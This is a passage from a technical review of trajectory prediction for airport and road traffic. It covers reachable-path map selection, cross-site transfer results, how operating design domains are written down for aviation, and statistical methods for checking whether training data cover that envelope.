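### Choosing the map by reachable path

If the hundred nearest map points are a poor description of an airfield, a better selection might improve the forecasts. In August 2026, Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026), in *DESCENT*, presented an airport network that selects the parts of the map an aircraft could reach. It works as follows:

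1. Before training, software merges the raw map into segments of up to 800 m on runways and 30 m elsewhere, and keeps the junctions and permitted directions.
2. For each aircraft, it finds the nearest segment whose direction roughly matches the aircraft's heading.
3. From there it follows every valid path forwards for up to 20 segments, which is 600 m of taxiway. If a path includes part of a runway, it adds the whole runway.
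4. It also follows the paths backwards, to include where the aircraft may have come from.

The limits depend on the type of segment rather than the aircraft's current speed, because an aircraft standing at the start of a runway may travel much farther in the next 50 seconds than one taxiing to a terminal. The selection is still about 75% smaller than the complete map. Training also penalizes forecasts that leave the runways and taxiways.

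Prutsch and colleagues compared three ways of selecting the map at Boston, San Francisco and Anchorage. They scored the most safety-critical aircraft or vehicle in each scene, chosen mainly for being near a possible conflict point. The average final error was 140.8 m with the 50 nearest segments, 91.7 m with all segments within 300 m, and 62.7 m with the reachable paths. The reachable paths probably did better partly because they extend farther. At Anchorage the true paths average more than 700 m, so a 300 m circle often excludes the aircraft's final position. A larger circle might have narrowed the gap, but it would also have included more irrelevant taxiways.

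The complete network has 3.2 million parameters, compared with about 90 million for the Amelia network, but takes about twice as long to run. In tests at the airports where each network had trained, the complete network was more accurate on 50-second forecasts. For the most critical agent, its final error averaged 66.9 m over eight airports, compared with 105.4 m for the Amelia network. For a randomly chosen agent, its average error over the whole forecast was 16.9 m across all ten airports, compared with 22.4 m. Over 20 seconds the gain was smaller, and at Newark the Amelia network was more accurate for critical agents.

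### Problems with the older figures

Prutsch and colleagues could not reproduce the published Amelia results using the official code and the trained networks that the Amelia team had released. They attribute the differences to later revisions of the code. Trained networks for San Francisco and Seattle were not available, so they used the published figures for those two airports.

The average error across the ten airports hardly changed (22.37 m instead of 22.18 m), but the errors at individual airports changed much more. At JFK, the local network's error was 22.43 m, 31% above the published 17.11 m. At New Orleans it was 11.42 m instead of 9.89 m, and at Anchorage it was 34.90 m instead of 38.84 m.

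These differences are larger than the transfer effects at JFK and Los Angeles. If the re-run figure replaced the published one for JFK, the seven-airport network would appear 21% better than the local network instead of 4% worse. New Orleans would still show a loss, of 74%. These checks are rough because Prutsch and colleagues re-ran the local networks but not the seven-airport one. They suggest that the large loss at New Orleans is real and that the small changes at the other two airports are too uncertain to interpret.

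Prutsch and colleagues also trained a single network on all ten airports and tested it on the same ten. They call this a cross-airport evaluation, but it doesn't show how the network would perform at an airport outside its training data. The network's average error was 18.28 m, 8% higher than the 16.91 m of their local networks.

The result can still help identify which airports benefit from shared training. The table gives the average error over 50 seconds for local networks and for a network trained on all ten airports.

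| Airport | Amelia, local to shared | DESCENT, local to shared |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 36.08 m to 29.73 m (−18%) | 20.24 m to 22.75 m (+12%) |
| Anchorage | 38.84 m to 30.19 m (−22%) | 20.34 m to 24.08 m (+18%) |
| New Orleans | 9.89 m to 12.31 m (+24%) | 10.38 m to 10.10 m (−3%) |
| JFK | 17.11 m to 17.00 m (−1%) | 20.51 m to 17.85 m (−13%) |

Training on other airports' data helped the Amelia network at Los Angeles and Anchorage and hurt it at New Orleans. With DESCENT, all three effects reversed, so whether an airport benefits from other airports' data depends on the network as well as the site. When trained only on Los Angeles data, DESCENT had an error of 20.24 m there, which confirms that the Amelia network trained only on that airport was far from the best achievable. This made the seven-airport Amelia network look good by comparison.

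Selecting the map by reachable path could plausibly help at an unfamiliar airport, because the selected map describes possible routes in the same way whether taxiways are dense or sparse. Testing this would require training DESCENT without some airports, as Amelia did.

### Lane changes after a crash

Road studies that move a predictor from one site to another don't always measure how much accuracy it loses. *SWIFT* (2026) compares networks trained on one US freeway and tested on another. In the move from I-80 to US-101, the paper's own network had an error at five seconds that was 16% lower than one competing network's and 27% lower than another's. This ranks the networks on an unfamiliar road, but measuring how much accuracy each lost also requires its error on the original road.

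The quality of the original recordings can also affect how well a predictor transfers. In *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones*, Laughter (2026) trained a network on unfiltered recordings from the same two US freeways before adapting it to a Chinese merging area. The network transferred poorly, which he attributes to known measurement errors in the US data, so the change of site may not have been the main problem.

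Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, provide a cleaner comparison because the manoeuvre is the same at all three sites and drones recorded it at each. For a year they filmed the morning rush at a busy merging section in Nanjing, China, recording 50 crashes and extracting 1,374 lane changes by drivers who had to get around the crashed vehicles.

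These lane changes differ from ordinary ones at the same place. In 79% of them, at least one driver in the target lane refused to let the other vehicle in, compared with 22% of optional lane changes and 29% of those forced by the end of a merging lane. The lane changes after a crash began at an average speed of only 1.3 m/s. Ordinary recordings from a site may therefore cover its layout well but not show how drivers behave after a crash there.

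Chen and colleagues trained several networks on 70% of the lane changes and tested them on the rest. They then tested two of the networks, without retraining, on another expressway in Nanjing and on one in Chongqing. The two were CS-LSTM, the most accurate of the five existing networks they had tried, and their own network, which also predicts whether the driver behind will yield. Both received one second of history. The table shows the average error over five seconds.

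| Test site | Lane changes recorded | CS-LSTM | Chen and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original site, Nanjing | 1,374 | 0.803 m | 0.713 m |
| Second site, Nanjing | 325 | 0.917 m (+14%) | 0.761 m (+7%) |
| Third site, Chongqing | 117 | 0.970 m (+21%) | 0.784 m (+10%) |

CS-LSTM did 14% worse at the second site and 21% worse at the third. The network that predicts yielding lost about half as much accuracy, possibly because a driver's refusal to yield affects the manoeuvre in a similar way at every site. All the losses were small in absolute terms, at most 17 cm, because the vehicles were moving slowly.

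The percentages may reflect more than the change of site. Chen and colleagues split the original site's lane changes at random between training and testing, and each crash produced 27 lane changes on average. Lane changes around the same crashed vehicles could therefore appear in both sets, which would make the original error look too low. Some of the increase at the other sites may come from testing on new crashes, and would have appeared at the original site too if the researchers had kept whole crashes for testing. They also did not train a network at either of the other sites, so the increase may partly reflect traffic that is harder to predict there.

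## How the operating envelope of a site is written down

To judge whether training data suit a new site, an engineer has to compare them with a description of the site. The description has to list measurable quantities, their units and limits, and the combinations in which they occur. For example, a list that included the density of map points would have shown that the New Orleans map is unusually sparse.

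### The whole system and its learned part

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that distinguishes the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the whole system must work, from the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions for the system's learned part in more detail. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that carmakers usually apply the term ODD to the whole vehicle.

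Suppose a driverless baggage tractor works on an airport apron, the area where aircraft park. It normally uses a learned predictor, but on ice it slows to walking pace and uses constant-velocity forecasts. Ice is then part of the tractor's OD but not of the predictor's ODD.

EASA expects some ODD ranges to be narrower than the system's, because the model doesn't perform well enough across the system's full range. In exceptional cases, an ODD range can be wider if the extra training data improve the model. The ODD can also contain quantities that matter only to the learned part, such as camera blur.

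Some quantities take a different form in the description of a system than in the description of the network inside it. Werner and colleagues wrote both descriptions for a system that warns pilots of collisions. The system works at altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network that recommends climbing or descending receives only the difference in altitude between two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute, so together they can close a gap of 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds that the network covers. The network's ODD therefore includes relative altitudes from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. A trajectory predictor that uses coordinates relative to one agent needs the same conversion from absolute positions to distances between agents.

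### An example for an airport apron

The entries below are for the baggage tractor on an invented apron.

| Quantity | Whole system (OD) | Learned predictor (ODD) | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent types | Aircraft, service vehicles, people on foot | Aircraft, service vehicles | Staff knowledge |
| Vehicle speed | 0 to 11 m/s | 0 to 14 m/s | Recorded traffic |
| Vehicle acceleration | −7 to 2 m/s² | Same | Physical limits |
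| Vehicle turn rate | 0 to 60° per second | Same | Physical limits |
| Aircraft speed | 0 to 10 m/s | 0 to 12 m/s | Recorded traffic |
| Angle between heading and direction of travel | 0 to 180° | Same | Staff knowledge |
| Agents within 50 m | 0 to 25 | 0 to 20 | Recorded traffic |
| Layout | 12 stands, 2 service roads | Same | Airport map |
| Surface | Dry, wet, icy | Dry, wet | Weather records |
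| Visibility | At least 50 m | At least 150 m | Site rules, sensor tests |
| Error in measured positions | Up to 0.5 m | Up to 0.3 m | Sensor specification |
| Temporary states | Closed lanes, parked equipment, fuel spills | Closed lanes shown on the map | Incident reports |

The ODD leaves out pedestrians because constant-velocity prediction has often been more accurate for them than learned prediction. It includes the angle between an aircraft's heading and its direction of travel, which reaches 180° whenever a tug pushes the aircraft backwards from its stand. The same entry in a list for road traffic might have prompted someone to ask about vehicles towed at an angle, like the pickup in Phoenix.

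Werner and colleagues use a similar table, based on the automotive standard ISO 34503. Each row is marked "include" or "exclude". The system must work in every combination of included values, and must be off in excluded conditions. Anything not listed is assumed to have no effect on the system, and someone has to check that assumption for each omission.

For the learned part, they add a column for the sensor that supplies each quantity and one for the distribution of its values. They could fill in the distribution only for quantities with a single constant value, because the others depend on data not yet collected. Their ODD also assumes that pilots react in 0 seconds and that GPS has no error. Neither assumption is realistic, but stating them lets a reviewer challenge them.

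### Where the ranges come from

Different sources can give different limits for the same quantity. Suppose the apron has a speed limit of 8 m/s, but a month of recordings includes a van at 11 m/s. A range based on the speed limit would leave out speeding drivers, like the one who hit a Cruise car in 2022. The recorded maximum isn't a firm limit either, since a longer recording might contain a faster van. Extending the predictor's range to 14 m/s provides a margin above that maximum.

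Tyre friction limits how hard a vehicle can brake. With a friction coefficient of 0.7 between tyres and dry concrete, the maximum deceleration is about 0.7 × 9.8 = 6.9 m/s², which is rounded to 7 in the table.

Incident reports add rare events, such as fuel spills. Staff may know about habits that a short recording would miss, such as drivers cutting across an empty stand when a flight is late.

If an engineer takes every range in the envelope from the training data, those data will automatically reach all the limits, and comparing them with the envelope will reveal little. Werner and colleagues recommend searching existing datasets for quantities missing from the list, but not deriving the whole list from them. EASA wants experts on both the system and its learned part to review the quantities, their ranges and how they depend on each other.

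### Combinations that physics or rules exclude

Not every combination of values in the table is possible. If service vehicles slide or tip over at a sideways acceleration above 5 m/s², their speed v and turn rate ω (in radians per second) must satisfy

v · ω ≤ 5 m/s²

At 11 m/s, this allows a turn rate of at most 0.45 radians (26°) per second. Turning at 60° per second at that speed would require a lateral acceleration of 11.5 m/s². The condition rules out about a fifth of the area covered by the system's speed and turn-rate ranges. Without it, the engineer might look for recordings of turns that no vehicle can make.

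A site rule is a weaker reason than physical impossibility to exclude a combination from the envelope. An airport may forbid driving behind an aircraft with its engines running, but a driver can still do it, so the combination belongs in the envelope unless something physically prevents it, such as a barrier.

EASA's guidance allows the range of one quantity to depend on the value of another. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table can't express such dependencies, or anything that involves time. It can only give the full range of each quantity across all conditions. The apron table has the same limitation, so the engineer would need to write these separately, for example that vehicles drive at no more than 4 m/s when visibility is below 150 m.

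### Sorting data against the list

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines categories for the data that a learned model can encounter. Its example is a model used during take-off, where altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) define the operational design domain (ODD).

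The software component containing the model has to cover speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train the model on them, so the model's ODD starts at 0 feet. The component must handle airports below sea level in some other way. The examples in the table refer to the model's ODD.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
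|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One quantity at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several quantities at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | Several quantities at their limits, in a combination outside the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
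| Outlier | Data outside the ODD, including infeasible corner cases | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
| Inlier | Data that appear to be inside the ODD because of an error | An altitude of 20,000 feet entered as 2,000, at Mach 0.35 |
| Novelty | Data inside every listed range that should be outside, because the list lacks a quantity | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air, when temperature isn't listed |

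A data point's category depends on the domain it is compared with. A take-off at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component that contains the model.

Inliers and novelties are hard to detect because every value is within its range. For example, if an aircraft taxis on the apron at 10 knots (about 5 m/s) and the software reads the speed as 10 m/s, that reading could be an inlier. Comparing that reading with a measurement from an independent sensor could reveal the error.

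A fully loaded baggage train could be a novelty, because the apron table doesn't list load. If all the recorded trains were empty, the predictor may predict that a full one will stop sooner than it can. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring during operation may not detect novelties. They argue that if the software could recognise a novelty, the relevant quantity would already be in the ODD. They therefore put most of the effort into finding the right quantities during design, although checks on the model's output can sometimes catch the effects of a novelty.

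### Scenario catalogues and scene graphs

A scenario catalogue describes sequences of events instead of separate quantities. One entry might be "a tug stops for an aircraft leaving its stand, then drives on before the aircraft has cleared the lane". This records the order of events and how the agents interact, which the apron table can't. But the same entry fits a tug approaching at 2 m/s or at 10 m/s, so each scenario still needs ranges. Kaakai and colleagues describe the automotive approach to ODDs as scenario-based and their own as data-centric. It makes sense to combine the two for a site where agents interact a lot.

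Another option is to describe each scene as a knowledge graph, a network of labelled objects and the relations between them. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, did this for nuPlan recordings from Singapore and Boston. Every half second of driving became a graph of the lanes, crossings and road users around the recording vehicle, including map elements within 50 m. The researchers then searched the graphs for nine patterns:

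- driving on a straight road
- approaching an intersection, or crossing one
- entering, driving on or leaving a roundabout
- approaching a pedestrian crossing
- having a vehicle ahead, or one behind.

A scene can match several patterns at once, and its type is the set of patterns that it matches. The researchers counted how often each type occurred in the training data and calculated a competence score:

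coverage = min(n, c) / n

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Here c is the number of training scenes of the same type, and n is the number considered sufficient. Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of traffic. If n is 2,000, a type with 500 training scenes has a coverage of 500/2,000 = 0.25. If its complexity is 0.2, its competence is 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2.

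Braat and colleagues trained the AutoBot network on the Singapore data and tested it on scenes from Boston. Higher competence scores were only weakly associated with lower error. The correlation was between −0.09 and −0.10 for each of the four error measures, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. The miss rate rose between the lowest competence scores and the middle ones. One reason is that an unfamiliar scene can still be easy to predict. In one scene with a low competence score, the network correctly predicted that a vehicle would remain stationary behind another.

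The correlation may also be weak because the nine patterns don't record which side of the road traffic uses. A left turn in Singapore therefore counts as experience for a left turn in Boston, although only the one in Boston crosses oncoming traffic. The published correlations are also for the combined score, and complex scenes tend to be harder to predict with any training data, so the results don't show that coverage itself helped to predict errors.

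The graphs are more convincing as a way to find out what a dataset contains. With them, only 508 of the 179,144 scenes from Singapore were identified as roundabout scenes. About 3% of the Singapore scenes and 2% of the Boston scenes matched none of the patterns, including one in which the car seemed to be in a parking lot. An engineer can use these unmatched scenes to find gaps in the list of patterns.

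### What regulators and standards ask for

Under EASA's 2024 guidance, developers should define the quantities in the ODD, set requirements for the data, collect data that match the ODD and verify that the data meet the requirements. Two of these requirements are completeness and representativeness. Completeness is similar to coverage and means that the data should extend across the whole ODD. Representativeness means that the data should be independent samples with the right distribution. If the apron is wet 10% of the time, a dataset in which half the scenes are wet could be complete but would not be representative.

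The guidance suggests several ways to check both properties, such as dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data in each, but it does not set a general pass mark. EASA expects developers to assess completeness case by case, usually with extensive expert judgement.

The objectives are not yet binding rules. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal will apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that it was due in 2026.

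Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal. The rulemaking task also covers airports, so later rules could affect predictors used there. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft update of its guidance, adding more automated systems and other AI techniques, with comments due by August 12.

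For road vehicles, ISO 34503 sets out how to describe an ODD, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI. The software company Ansys summarises the data requirements as a lifecycle that runs from safety analysis to dataset maintenance. The properties to consider include completeness, representativeness and traceability. The aviation industry is preparing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which Werner and colleagues expected to appear in 2026. Kaakai and colleagues developed their data categories for this standard.

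### Conditions that nobody thought to list

The main objection to listing a site's operating conditions is that people can't list conditions they haven't imagined. Expert review helps only if at least one reviewer thinks of the missing condition. If nobody does, checking the data against the list won't show whether the data covers that condition.

The usual reply is that operators should revise the list as they gain experience. In the take-off example, Kaakai and colleagues suppose that the ODD stops at Mach 0.4 and that heavy cargo aircraft turn out to exceed that speed. After analyzing these outliers, the developer would either extend the range to Mach 0.5 or state that the system is not for cargo aircraft.

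A quantity missing from the list is harder to find than a range that is too narrow, because it has no limits for a value to fall outside. Prediction errors can help reveal it, since the true path is known within seconds or minutes and software can compare it with every forecast. On the apron, an engineer could collect the largest errors among scenes inside the ODD, notice that many involve full baggage trains, and add load to the list. This works only if the site keeps information that the predictor doesn't use, such as video that shows the load.

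Rare events are also slow to appear in revisions of the list. If an event occurs at random times, once a year on average, the chance of recording it within three months is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. Pooling three months of records from 20 airports with the same rate would raise the chance to 1 − e^(−5), or 99%. The event still has to happen somewhere before anyone can learn from it, so the system needs a safe response to unlisted conditions.

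## How to check that the data cover the envelope

Once the operating envelope is written down, an engineer can check the recordings against it for coverage and representativeness, both of which EASA also asks for. Coverage is how much of the envelope contains at least some data. Representativeness is how closely the proportions in the data match those expected in operation. A dataset can have either property without the other.

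| Check | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range used | How much of the span between a quantity's limits the data reach | Holes within the range |
| Bins filled | The share of a quantity's intervals that contain data | Missing combinations |
| Pairs filled | The share of two-way combinations that contain data | Missing combinations of three or more |
| Density in several dimensions | Where data are thick, thin or absent in the full space | Whether the amounts match real traffic |
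| Proportions | How closely the data match the site's normal mix | Whether the forecasts are accurate |
| Model error by region | How accurate the forecasts are in each part of the envelope | Regions without test data |

It makes sense to check each quantity on its own first, because a gap in one quantity is also a gap in every combination that includes it.

### Range used and bins filled

This example uses the service vehicles on the invented apron and five quantities that affect how well the predictor can forecast their motion: speed, turn rate, the number of other agents within 50 m, visibility, and the estimated error in the vehicle's measured position. The engineer describes each of the airport's 20,000 recorded tracks by its five values at the moment a forecast would begin.

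The fastest recorded van travelled at 11 m/s and the predictor's ODD goes up to 14 m/s, so the data cover 11/14 = 79% of the speed range. A single faulty reading of 14 m/s would raise this figure to 100%. The figure also doesn't show whether the data include any vehicles travelling at, say, 4 to 6 m/s.

Dividing the range into bins reveals such holes. With ten speed bins of 1.4 m/s each, the van at 11 m/s falls in the eighth bin, and the top two are empty. The result depends on bin width. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², a vehicle at the lowest speed in the eighth bin needs 9.6 m to stop, and one at the highest speed needs 12.5 m. If this 3 m difference matters for planning, the bins should be narrower at high speeds.

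One track is enough to fill a bin, but not to train or test a predictor there. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, therefore require a minimum number of examples, n, and give partial credit below it:

coverage(n) = Σᵢ min(n, Nᵢ) / (n · K)

Nᵢ is the number of examples in the i-th category and K is the number of categories. If three categories hold 50, 10 and 2 tracks and n is 10, coverage is (10 + 10 + 2) / 30 = 73%. The 40 surplus tracks in the first category don't make up for the shortage in the third.

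There is no standard value for n. In their nuPlan study, Braat and colleagues set it to the average number of scenes per type in the dataset. This helps compare types within one dataset, but because the threshold shrinks with the dataset, it can't show that any type has enough data.

### Pairs of quantities

Suppose the airport replaces some ordinary tracks with test drives at up to 14 m/s, so that it still has 20,000 tracks and every bin of every quantity contains data. The next check is to bin the data by two quantities at a time. Five quantities form ten pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 cells, for a total of 1,000 pairwise cells.

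Some of the 1,000 pairwise cells are impossible. The previous section assumed that a service vehicle slides or tips over if its speed times its turn rate exceeds 5 m/s². This rules out 24 of the 100 cells for speed and turn rate, leaving 976 pairwise cells. Each track fills one cell in each of the ten pairs, so 20,000 tracks would average 200 per cell and might well fill every possible cell.

The method comes from software engineering, where it is called combinatorial testing. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies it to image data, to design test sets and to find which combinations a dataset lacks.

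De Gelder and colleagues used a similar two-way check on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as following another vehicle, and counted how often each category occurred with each of 18 tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". All 180 combinations had at least 10 examples. When they required 100 examples, only some tags still had full coverage.

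They also checked their list of categories against the data. About a quarter of the recorded moments matched no category, because no vehicle was in a relevant position. One extra category, driving with no vehicle ahead, would have covered all of them.

Full coverage of pairs can leave many larger combinations empty. In this example, four tracks are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Track | Speed | Visibility | Traffic |
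|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | Good | Light |
| 2 | Slow | Poor | Heavy |
| 3 | Fast | Good | Heavy |
| 4 | Fast | Poor | Light |

Four of the eight three-way combinations are missing, including a fast vehicle in poor visibility and heavy traffic, which is probably the most dangerous.

### All the combinations at once

Five quantities with ten bins each make 10⁵ = 100,000 cells. Since each track is in one cell, 20,000 tracks can fill at most a fifth of them. The limit on speed and turn rate makes 24,000 cells impossible, so the tracks can fill at most 26% of the remaining 76,000. Adding a sixth quantity with ten bins would reduce this maximum to 2.6%.

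Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give an example with road signs. Its 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find that there is no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't cover everything, and ask developers to explain why the remaining gaps are acceptable.

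Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried the full count on data from simulated encounters between aircraft. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, had 1.97 million rows of data for a neural network that tells pilots to climb or descend. They began with five quantities, which made 55,296,000 cells. Two of the five, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the network's previous advice, were reduced to a single bin each. That left 192,000 cells:

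100 relative altitudes × 32 vertical speeds × 60 times to closest approach

The data filled 6,455 of the cells, or 3.4%. Each filled cell held about 305 rows on average, so the simulations had mostly repeated similar situations.

The researchers then removed cells that they considered irrelevant to a collision. With t seconds to go, an aircraft that climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute can come within 100 feet of the other's altitude only if the gap between them is no more than

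100 + (3,200/60) · t feet

At 10 seconds the limit is 633 feet, so they excluded any larger gap. They also excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells, and the data filled 2,001 of them, or 2.6%.

Coverage fell because more than two thirds of the filled cells were in the excluded part, probably because an aircraft that follows the network's advice soon starts moving away from the other one. The altitude exclusion is better justified than the exclusion of aircraft that are moving apart. It follows from how fast the aircraft can climb or descend, whereas aircraft that are moving apart can turn back towards each other. A trajectory predictor would need data on both kinds of motion.

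This check produces a list of empty cells. Stefani and colleagues propose turning each one into a new simulated scenario and repeating the count until no empty cells remain. An airport can't stage tens of thousands of encounters on its apron, so it also needs to know which empty cells matter.

### How often traffic will enter an empty cell

Most of the 76,000 possible cells on the apron are empty, but traffic may almost never enter them. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next track will fall in an empty cell:

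chance ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of cells that contain exactly one track, and n is the total number of tracks. If 40 of the 20,000 tracks are alone in their cells, the estimate is 40/20,000 = 0.2%. At 500 vehicle movements a day, about one a day would enter a cell with no data.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. If we take one track out of the dataset and treat it as a new arrival, it falls in an empty cell only if it was alone in its cell. Repeating this for all 20,000 tracks gives 40 arrivals in empty cells.

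The estimate complements the count of cells. If only 40 tracks are alone in their cells, every other track shares a cell with at least one more, so the data fill at most 10,020 of the 100,000 cells. About 90% or more of the cells are therefore empty, but they receive only about 0.2% of the traffic. Impossible cells don't affect the estimate, because no traffic enters them.

This estimate is uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives an upper bound of about 0.62/n on the mean squared error. For 20,000 tracks, that means a typical error of at most about 0.56 percentage points, nearly three times the estimate. This worst case occurs when over 40% of the tracks are alone in their cells. With only 40 such tracks, the typical error is probably below 0.1 percentage points.

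The main assumption is that the tracks are independent draws from the traffic the predictor will be used on. Recordings often violate it. If the 20,000 tracks were actually one-second steps from 500 longer journeys, most steps would share a cell with the step before or after, and hardly any would be the only one in their cell. The estimate would then be close to zero even if the next journey had a good chance of entering a cell with no recorded data.

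Pananjady and colleagues show how large the error can be. They consider a process that usually stays in its current cell and occasionally jumps to a random one, with far more cells than samples. If it jumps 1% of the time, the Good–Turing estimate averages no more than 1%, but the true chance is at least 75%. Their correction ignores a sample's neighbours in time when checking whether its cell is otherwise empty. The ignored period has to be longer than the time it takes for the process's state to become nearly independent of its earlier state.

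On the apron, the simplest precaution is to count each journey once, but this doesn't remove dependence that lasts longer than a journey. At 500 movements a day, 20,000 tracks cover 40 days. If those days were all in summer, the 0.2% applies only to summer traffic. Snow, a new airline or a closed taxiway could raise it.

A cell with one track is hardly better than an empty one, so the engineer may want to estimate the chance that a new track enters a cell with fewer than m tracks. The estimate is the share of existing tracks in cells that hold m or fewer. If 600 of the 20,000 tracks are in cells with at most five, about 3% of new traffic will enter a cell with fewer than five.

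Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, call this share the blind-spot mass and apply it to machine learning. They measured how it changes as the data are described in more detail. Recordings from motion sensors worn by two people had 14 states when divided only by activity, such as walking. Dividing them also by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78 states and a larger blind-spot mass. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples.

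The 95% therefore depends partly on the chosen bins, and any Good–Turing figure should be reported with its bin widths. Pal and colleagues also used each state's share of the sample as its probability. This gives states absent from the sample a probability of zero, so their calculation leaves out the probability that the Good–Turing formula is meant to estimate.

### Measuring density without cells

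Cells have hard edges, so vehicles at 9.79 m/s and 9.81 m/s can fall in different cells. Other measures use the positions of the data points directly.

The usefulness of the tracks' convex hull is disputed for raw inputs, and the hull has three weaknesses even when it covers only a few physical quantities. It can't show whether a hole in the data has been filled, because new points inside the hull don't change it. It becomes slow to compute as the number of quantities grows. It can also include impossible combinations. On the apron, a vehicle can travel at 14 m/s while turning at 20° per second, or at 4.7 m/s while turning at 60° per second. The point halfway between them, 9.4 m/s and 40° per second, is inside the hull but would require a sideways acceleration of about 6.5 m/s², above the limit of 5 m/s².

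*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) compares several ways of recovering the boundary of an operating domain from samples. The hull did poorly in these tests, and on domains with dents it was substantially less accurate than the paper's own density-like method.

A second approach draws a sphere around each data point and counts the space inside the spheres as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius, and it can exceed 100% when overlaps are counted more than once. For example, if ten vehicles travel at speeds between 10 and 11 m/s and each covers 1 m/s on either side, their intervals add up to 20 m/s. That is more than the whole 14 m/s range, although together they cover only 9 to 12 m/s.

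Kernel density estimation replaces each sphere with a smooth bump, highest at the data point and falling away with distance. The estimated density at a point x is the average height of all the bumps there:

density(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

K is the shape of the bump and xᵢ is the i-th data point. A hundred tracks in one place produce a high density there rather than a hundred overlapping regions. The estimate is low in holes as well as beyond the edges, so it can show where new data are needed. In 2024, Hirschle and colleagues compared the density estimate with hulls and spheres for aviation data, and Stefani and colleagues report that it scaled better and could locate thinly covered regions.

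The width of the bump has the same effect as the width of a bin. Wide bumps hide real holes in the data, while narrow ones show false gaps between ordinary tracks. With many quantities, the data are so sparse that no width works well. Density also has no natural threshold for sufficient coverage. De Gelder and colleagues point out that measures based on the error of a density estimate can never reach 100%, which makes it hard to decide when to stop collecting data.

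An engineer can therefore use density to find the sparse regions and then describe them in the terms of the ODD. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) suggests two simple methods, which are to calculate the ratio between the densities of the densest and sparsest regions and to search for the largest boxes that contain no data. The airport can use a result such as "no vehicles between 6 and 9 m/s when visibility is below 300 m" to decide what to record.

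### Comparing proportions

To check representativeness, the engineer needs a target distribution, which is the mix of conditions expected at the site. Three common measures compare the target with the data after the quantity is divided into k bins. Bin i contains a share pᵢ of the target and a share qᵢ of the data.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the data from the target is

D = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

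The divergence between the two distributions is zero if they are identical. It becomes infinite if any bin that should contain data is empty, so the analyst replaces the zero in each empty bin with a small number.

The chi-squared test compares the number of data points in each bin, n·qᵢ, with the expected number, n·pᵢ:

χ² = Σᵢ (n·qᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ)

The test rejects the data if χ² exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of bins. The threshold is usually set so that χ² would exceed it only 5% of the time if the data came from the target, which gives 3.84 for two bins and 123 for a hundred.

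Cramér's V, in the form used to compare data with a target, removes the effect of sample size:

V = √(χ² / n)

Suppose the apron is wet 10% of the time. The table compares four datasets of 20,000 tracks with this target.

| Share of wet tracks | KL divergence | χ² | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1% | 0.000006 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 35,556 | 1.33 |
| 0% | Infinite | 2,222 | 0.33 |

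The dataset with no wet tracks scores worst on KL divergence, which is most sensitive to missing data, whereas the half-wet dataset scores worst on Cramér's V, which is most sensitive to overrepresented rare conditions. For a safety audit, the KL ranking is usually more sensible, because a predictor trained on no wet-surface data is a bigger concern than one trained on too much.

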